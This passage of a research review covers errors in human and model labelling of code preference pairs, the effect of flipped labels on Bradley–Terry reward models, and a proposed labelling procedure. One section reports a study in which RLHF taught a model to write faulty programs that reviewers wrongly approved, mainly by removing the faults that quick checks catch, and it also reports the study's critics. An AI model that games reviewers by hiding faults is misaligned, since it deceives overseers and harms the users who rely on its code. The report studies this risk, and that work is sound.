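| Person | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT | More than a person | Most |
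| Person starting from CriticGPT's critique | About as many as CriticGPT | In between |

The combination worked because people mostly filtered the model's comments, deleting more often than they added their own. A comment from the model survived only if the person accepted it, which removed invented bugs. But faults that only the person would have noticed seldom entered the critique. A team that wants to catch those faults too would need to encourage people to add comments as well as delete them.

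In a separate experiment, seeing a critique of each program did not significantly help contractors choose between two solutions to a hard contest problem. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Of everything in the study, this task is the closest to labelling a preference pair. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was too weak for the material, because finding these correct and incorrect solutions had taken many attempts, while the critic got only one attempt at each. Newer models may do better, and so might contractors who could run the code.

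### What model comments do to human reviewers

Model comments can also change where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small Java and Python programs containing 48 planted problems. Most of the problems concerned maintainability, but some made the program behave wrongly. Some reviewers started without a review, some started with a GPT-4 review, and others started with a review that named every planted problem, which the researchers presented as a model's work. Each group produced 24 reviews.

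| Starting point | Planted problems found (median) | Different lines with comments, all reviews | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 484 | 42 min |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 371 | 56 min |
| A review naming every problem | 100% | 407 | 57 min |

GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. If developers had kept those and found half of the rest, the same share that reviewers found without help, they would have reached about 71%. Instead, they found no more than people working alone, because they kept most of the model's comments and added few of their own. GPT-4 missed, for example, a converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal numbers instead of base 16. A reviewer who follows the model's comments may never reach that line.

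Reviewers who saw the model's comments each commented on about as many lines as those who didn't, but the lines they chose overlapped more. Narrower attention therefore does most harm when a team uses several reviewers, because they become more likely to miss the same faults. With 24 reviews in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. There was no sign that the model's comments saved time, and neither time nor confidence differed by a statistically significant amount.

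Shi and colleagues measured the same danger more directly, with much newer models but mostly outside code. In one condition, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. On items Sonnet got wrong, the accuracy of human committees fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. On items Sonnet got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, so that figure alone would have hidden the loss of the corrections that made people useful. With another method, in which Gemini split the task into smaller questions, overall accuracy was 64.5%, but corrections fell by a similar amount. The researchers did not assign people to these conditions in a way that proves the help caused the changes.

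In theory, advice can't hurt someone who uses it perfectly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that such a person would discount any part of the advice they already knew, and would gain less the more the advice overlapped with their own knowledge. But real reviewers often can't tell how much a comment adds to what they already know. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a person who receives an answer with a persuasive explanation may simply defer to it.

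How much people rely on a model seems to depend on what it shows them. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only the search results and evidence it had found, they trusted it more appropriately, and their accuracy still improved. For code, a model could similarly show a reviewer that Program A returns 3 for the list 4, 8, −3, without adding that the program is wrong. The reviewer would then have to reread the task to decide whether 3 is correct, and might notice the word "positive". None of these studies tried this with code.

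The order of the reviews may matter too. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the model's comments only after the reviewer has finished a first review. That keeps the two judgements independent, so a disagreement between them is still informative, and the team can run the code to settle it. The recommendation is sensible, but they did not test it in their experiment, and developers may not like it. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, developers generally preferred a tool that presented its review at the start to one that waited for questions, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

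## What the errors do to preference data and how to build it

Teams that train a model on preference pairs usually keep only the choice between the two programs. The label doesn't show whether the developer read the task carefully or skipped the word "positive". A wrong label does more harm when the labels on similar pairs repeat the error than when they contradict it.

### How labels become scores

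Developers usually train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. For any two programs A and B with scores *r*_A and *r*_B,

P(A preferred) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. If people prefer A in a share *p* of many similar pairs, the learned gap is

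*r*_A − *r*_B = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Training on preference pairs uses only the difference between the two programs' scores. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, so a pair of faulty programs can teach the reward model which is better but not that both are wrong.

Some teams skip the reward model and train the code-writing model directly on the pairs, an alternative that *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes. Wrong labels affect that training too.

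### Random and systematic errors

Suppose careful reviewers would prefer a correct program to a faulty one 99% of the time. The gap in favour of the correct program is then ln(0.99 / 0.01), or about 4.6. Now suppose that 15% of the labels flip at random, because annotators click the wrong button or lose concentration. The share of labels that favour the correct program falls to

0.99 × 0.85 + 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.843

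and the gap shrinks to ln(0.843 / 0.157), or about 1.7. The reward model is less certain but still ranks the correct program higher. Random flips can't reverse the ranking as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels.

Errors that cluster on one type of fault can. If 60% of the labels for that type flip, the share in favour of the correct program is

0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.402

and the gap is about −0.4. The faulty program now has the higher score, so a model trained on these scores earns more reward for writing the fault. Collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

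Two collections can therefore have the same share of wrong labels and very different effects:

| Where the 15% of wrong labels fall | Pairs | Flipped labels among them | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all pairs | All | 15% | 1.7 |
| On one type of fault | The quarter with that fault | 60% | −0.4 |
| | The other three quarters | 0% | 4.6 |

This assumes that the reward model can detect the fault. If it can't distinguish the two groups of pairs, it learns the average gap of 1.7 for both.

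Random errors are also easier to correct. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) shows that random flips bias the learned preferences, and derives a training objective that removes the bias. If a share *e* of the labels flipped and a share *q* of the resulting labels favour the correct program, the original share was (*q* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*). With *q* = 0.843 and *e* = 0.15, this gives back 0.99. But a team that knows only the overall error rate of 15% would apply the same correction to clustered errors and make the problem worse, turning 0.402 into 0.36 and moving the gap from −0.4 to −0.6.

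*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that errors in preference data typically depend on the item, because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. The experiments on human reviewers suggest the same is true for code, since reviewers missed some faults far more often than others.

### Skipped requirements and invented faults

Annotators who see no difference between two programs should split about evenly, which gives a preference gap near zero. An unnoticed fault therefore reverses a preference only if annotators have some other reason to like the faulty program.

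A program that omits a requirement is often shorter because it does less, and this can lead reviewers to prefer it. In the revised averaging task, Program A averages all the numbers, positive or not, in one line, while the correct Program C needs four. Suppose a panel of three notices the fault in 12% of such pairs, the rate worked out earlier for the missing quantity check, and otherwise picks the simpler program 70% of the time. Then the correct program gets only 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.3 = 38% of the labels, and the gap is about −0.5. The 70% is invented, but Liu and colleagues suspected that a preference for simplicity led all three developers to choose the wrong program in the task about lower-case letters.

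Letting panels answer "tie" when they see no difference would help, because the remaining labels would come mostly from panels that noticed the fault. If panels that missed the fault have to choose, their labels show a preference for short code.

Model judges that invent faults would bias the scores differently. A judge that wrongly reports a division by zero in Program C may rate a version higher if it has a second, useless check just before the division. If this happens often, the reward model learns to give higher scores to redundant checks, and the model trained on those scores writes more of them. The programs still work, so tests would not reveal the problem. A judge that invents a requirement could do more harm. If it treats ignoring words in the list as a requirement, it would reward code that hides bad data when the program should perhaps stop with an error.

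These two kinds of error affect different pairs, so they don't cancel out when a team mixes human and model labels. A reward model trained on the mixed labels could favour code that skips requirements and also checks for things that can't happen.

### What reward models learn from wrong labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effect of wrong labels by deliberately swapping labels in HH-RLHF, a public collection of chat replies. To halve the average score gap, Wu had to swap 16.3% of the labels at random for a reward model with 86 million parameters and 32.6% for one with 2 billion. The formula gives similar figures of about 8% for pairs on which 99% of people agree and about 25% for pairs that split them almost evenly.

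The usual check, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, showed little of the damage. With 10% of the labels swapped, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly with 30% swapped.

Which labels were wrong mattered more than how many. Wu also swapped 30% of the labels in two other ways. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest score gaps left most of the signal intact, while swapping them on the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. Pairs of programs that differ only in a subtle fault probably have small gaps, and judges get these pairs wrong most often.

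Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half of its labels swapped did no better than picking at random, and it had come to favour longer replies. Yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so a team that watched only the scores would have seen steady improvement. Training a model on such scores can make matters worse because the model learns to exploit the reward model's errors, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*.

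### Training against hurried reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used contest problems to test whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could teach a model to write code whose faults reviewers miss. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs. They approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs after RLHF than before, although the share of correct programs had barely changed. Their false acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

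The students were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the familiar edge-case mistakes that students often looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Training seems to have removed the faults that a quick check finds and left others in place.

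Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train on in the programming experiment, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. They chose two because students in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between the students themselves. When the researchers rewarded the model for passing all the tests, more of its programs were correct, and the wrong ones misled students far less often. The weak reward therefore seems to have caused much of the effect.

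In a later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the study's code and disputed how much the study shows about ordinary training. They mainly object to a second experiment, in which a model answered questions about stories. The training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained the answer, and the reward model did not see the story at all. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing. When they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading effect on the reward model disappeared.

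The critics did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, but they found that the latter's training program had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to review. They write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result. In a reply on the same page, Wen's team argues that cutting long inputs is common in practice and stands by its conclusion.

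The students approved more wrong programs, but nobody has shown how large the effect would be with complete descriptions and real human labels. Chandna and his co-authors don't dispute the general risk that a model trained for approval will learn to exploit its reviewers' weaknesses.

### Judging programs by what they do

Running programs gives annotators and model judges more evidence than reading them. On the *BigCodeArena* platform, people see two models' programs side by side and can run, try out and edit them before voting. The researchers asked 15 models to predict 4,731 of these votes, once from the code alone and once with the results of running it, such as error messages or a screenshot of a web page. The models could answer "first", "second" or "tie".

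| Model judge | Agreement with voters, code only | With execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 models improved, and the two InternVL3 models got worse. GPT-4o gained most on programs that draw diagrams, going from 55.7% to 69.8%. Overlapping labels are hard to detect in source code but easy to see in a screenshot. The judges saw only the first screen, while the voters could click through the whole program, so judges that can use the program might agree with voters more often. These models are also no longer current.

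We can learn less about the human labels from these results. The researchers kept only votes from conversations in which the code had run, so they have no votes from people who only read it. Agreeing with a voter also doesn't make a judgment correct, since people may have voted for a program because it worked, looked better or was easier to change.

### What developers and model judges value

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* tries to separate such reasons with a method called TRACE. A model and human annotators first describe how the programs in a pair can differ, such as in error handling or clarity. A model then marks which program in each pair does better on each point. Finally, a statistical model estimates how much weight developers and each judge give to each point.

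The researchers used about 500 pairs of programs from each of three kinds of work. Developers had chosen between the programs in each pair while coding or chatting with a model. Among verdicts that stayed the same when the two programs were shown in the opposite order, the best of 13 judges agreed with the developer in 68% of code completions, 67% of chat answers and 56% of requested edits.

In code completion, the judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code works and follows logically, and less to whether it is explicit and clear. In one task about share prices, most judges preferred a compact loop, but the developer chose a version that writes out the first day's result separately. The judges also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, they overvalued explanations and undervalued details specific to the user's problem.

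Whether this counts as an error depends on what the judge was asked. If the question is which program works, the judge's answer should depend mostly on correctness. When a developer has picked a faulty completion because it was easier to read, a judge that disagrees may give a better label for correctness, even though its answer is a worse prediction of the developer's choice.

Other developers did not always agree with the original one either. On 30 pairs for each kind of work, a majority of annotators agreed with the developer on 83% of completions, 70% of chat answers and 67% of edits. These figures are rough because there were so few pairs, but they suggest that even a perfect judge of code would often fail to predict what a particular developer wants.

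### Correctness and taste

If two annotators disagree about whether Program A returns 6 for the list 4, 8, −3, one of them is wrong, but both may have good reasons for disagreeing about whether it needs a comment.

Experts differ widely in which of two working programs they prefer. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues had 73 experts rate 2,944 pairs of working Python programs that differed in comments, division into functions, readability or computational complexity. Three experts rated each pair on a six-point scale, from strongly preferring one program to strongly preferring the other. Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, and by 1.93 points when the programs differed in their comments. Random ratings would have differed by 1.94 points on average, so the experts agreed about comments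 barely more than they would have by chance.

Some of the differences are partly objective. A program with lower computational complexity will finish sooner on large inputs. But whether the speed is worth extra code depends on how large the inputs are, which the experts had to imagine.

A model's answers can't replace these opinions. GPT-5 mini's ratings were spread over the scale much like the experts' ratings, but on individual pairs they differed from the experts' average by 1.85 points. The model was also inconsistent. It was asked whether it preferred, for example, many comments or few, and then asked to choose between a program with many and a program with few. Its two answers matched only 25% of the time.

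The reward model formula can handle disagreement about taste. If two of three annotators prefer the program with more comments, a team can train towards a probability of two thirds, which gives a gap of ln 2, or about 0.7, between the two programs' rewards. Treating correctness the same way would be a mistake. If one of three reviewers notices that Program A ignores the word "positive", the right probability isn't one third.

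Teams should ask about correctness and taste separately, because a single label for "better" doesn't show which one decided the choice. A judge may prefer a neat program that fails a requirement to an untidy one that works.

A team can also turn some matters of taste into requirements by writing them down. If the task description asks for short functions, a reviewer doesn't have to guess whether the author likes them. *SWE-IF* lists 30 coding instructions, including some about style, that a program can check. Across 31 models, a score that combined whether the code worked with whether it followed such instructions matched human preferences better than either measure alone.

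### Deciding which pairs people should label

People can't judge every pair at 23 minutes for a panel of three, so some systems learn which pairs to send to people. *RLTHF* (2025) starts with labels from GPT-4o, trains a reward model on them and then asks people to label selected pairs over several rounds. On HH-RLHF, people labelled only 6% of the pairs, and accuracy on separate test pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a collection of summaries, labelling 7% raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Concentrating the same number of human labels on a half or a quarter of the data worked better than spreading them over all of it.

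*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses human-verified pairs to find where its reward model goes wrong, then finds similar pairs in a large unlabelled collection and has models label them. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses only models. Its system defaults to a reward model that needs little compute and passes a pair to a stronger model judge when the reward model is uncertain.

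These results don't show that routing works for code, because HH-RLHF and TL;DR contain replies and summaries, and accuracy on them means agreement with human preferences. The closest evidence for software comes from Ahmed and colleagues, who used confidence-based labelling but measured agreement between annotators and did not train a reward model.

Systematic errors also limit any system that uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which pairs to review. When 60% of the labels for a fault are wrong, the reward model gives the correct program a probability of 40%, which is close enough to even that the system may flag the pair for review. When 95% are wrong, the probability falls to 6%, which looks like a confident judgment. Uncertainty can reveal faults that some annotators notice, but not those that nearly everyone misses. Comparing the reward model with verified pairs, as *Skywork-Reward-V2*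 does, avoids this problem only if the verified pairs include such faults and the people who checked the pairs caught them.

People are not always better than models at judging code. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people did far worse than the best model on security, so sending every difficult pair to a person would make the security labels worse.

### A procedure for labelling a pair

The evidence on reviewers, model judges and running code suggests the following procedure:

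1. List the requirements in the task description, and note what it leaves open.
2. Have a person and a model propose inputs for each requirement, including edge cases.
3. Run both programs on all the inputs.
4. Ask a person and a model separately for a verdict and a reason, with a tie as one possible answer.
5. Send conflicts to an expert, along with a random sample of the pairs on which the person and the model agree.
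6. Store the ties, the reasons and the source of each label.

For example, the description of the revised averaging task for Programs A and B requires them to count only positive numbers, return their average, and return zero if there are none. It leaves open what should happen if the list contains words, so the team avoids false rejections by not testing that case.

The person suggests an ordinary list and one with a negative number. The model adds a list with a zero, one with no positive numbers and an empty one. Running the programs gives these results:

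| Input | Required | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4, 8, −3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 0, 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| −1, −2 | 0 | −1.5 | Crash |
| Empty list | 0 | Crash | Crash |

The reviewer prefers Program A because Program B crashes on the list −1, −2, while the model prefers Program B because Program A counts negative numbers. Both reasons are true, so running the code again won't settle the conflict, and the pair goes to an expert. The expert points out that Program A is also wrong on −1, −2, where it returns −1.5, and that users are less likely to notice a plausible number than a crash. Program A also fails on ordinary lists that Program B handles. The expert chooses Program B and marks both programs as incorrect.

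| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Better program | B |
| Correct programs | Neither |
| Requirements broken by A | Count only positive numbers; return zero if there are none |
| Requirements broken by B | Return zero if there are none |
| Verdicts | Reviewer: A. Model: B. Expert: B |
| Source of the label | Expert, after a conflict, with execution results |

The note that neither program is correct matters because the label "B is better" can only raise Program B's score relative to Program A's. To teach the reward model that B is also faulty, the team needs another pair, such as B and a correct Program C, with C labeled better.

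A tie also needs a note saying whether both programs were correct or both were broken. If the team stores "tie" and "both bad" as one answer, as *BigCodeArena* does for its rankings, the two cases will look the same in the training data. Keeping the answers separate lets the team use correct pairs to collect opinions on style and broken pairs to find out what is missing.

### How well tested each step is

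| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| List the requirements | Mixed results with model judges; no direct test with human reviewers | Partly tested |
| Propose inputs | Models chose useful inputs for short programs but often predicted the wrong outputs | Tested with models |
| Run both programs | Better verdicts by model judges on difficult problems | Tested |
| Collect separate verdicts with reasons | Model advice led people to make fewer corrections, mostly outside code | Inferred |
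| Send conflicts to an expert | A second person improved on a three-person vote in decisions outside code | Inferred for code |
| Keep ties and sources | No experiment | Inferred |

None of these experiments tested the whole procedure. Running the programs has the strongest support, and it can produce labels without annotators. *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, entirely on labels from tests. The judge reads two programs without running them and picks one. On contest problems with both passing and failing candidates, its final choice passed 90.2% of the time, compared with 53.2% for a random choice. Over all the problems, its choices passed 84.7% of the time, against 86.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it cost less than a hundredth as much. But tests provided both the labels and the final scores, so a fault that the tests miss would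 not show up in either. Contest problems also come with many tests, which most everyday tasks lack.

Keeping the verdicts separate matters for models as well as people. Wu told models which of two replies they had preferred and then pressed them to switch. The median model switched 91.4% of the time. A model judge that sees a developer's verdict before giving its own may therefore mostly repeat it.

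Reasons are useful mainly when someone can check them. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between two replies and then justified their choice, but the page sometimes showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of these swaps, and many praised the wrong reply. So the reason an annotator gives afterwards may have had little to do with the choice. But if the reason includes a specific input, the team can run the program on it to check whether the objection holds, whatever led the annotator to make it.

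A team that records the source of each label can later remove the labels that came from a faulty judge or test and keep the rest. Wu mentions a scoring error in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of preference data, that people found by manual inspection months after the data was released. Correcting the scores changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples.

The random sample of agreed pairs is meant to catch faults that both judges miss, which would otherwise never reach the expert. Its results need sorting by type of fault. Suppose one type makes up 5% of the pairs and 60% of its labels are wrong, while the labels for all other types are right. A sample of 200 pairs would then contain about six wrong labels, an error rate of 3%, which most teams would accept. Sorting the sample by type would show that about six of the ten labels for that one fault are wrong.
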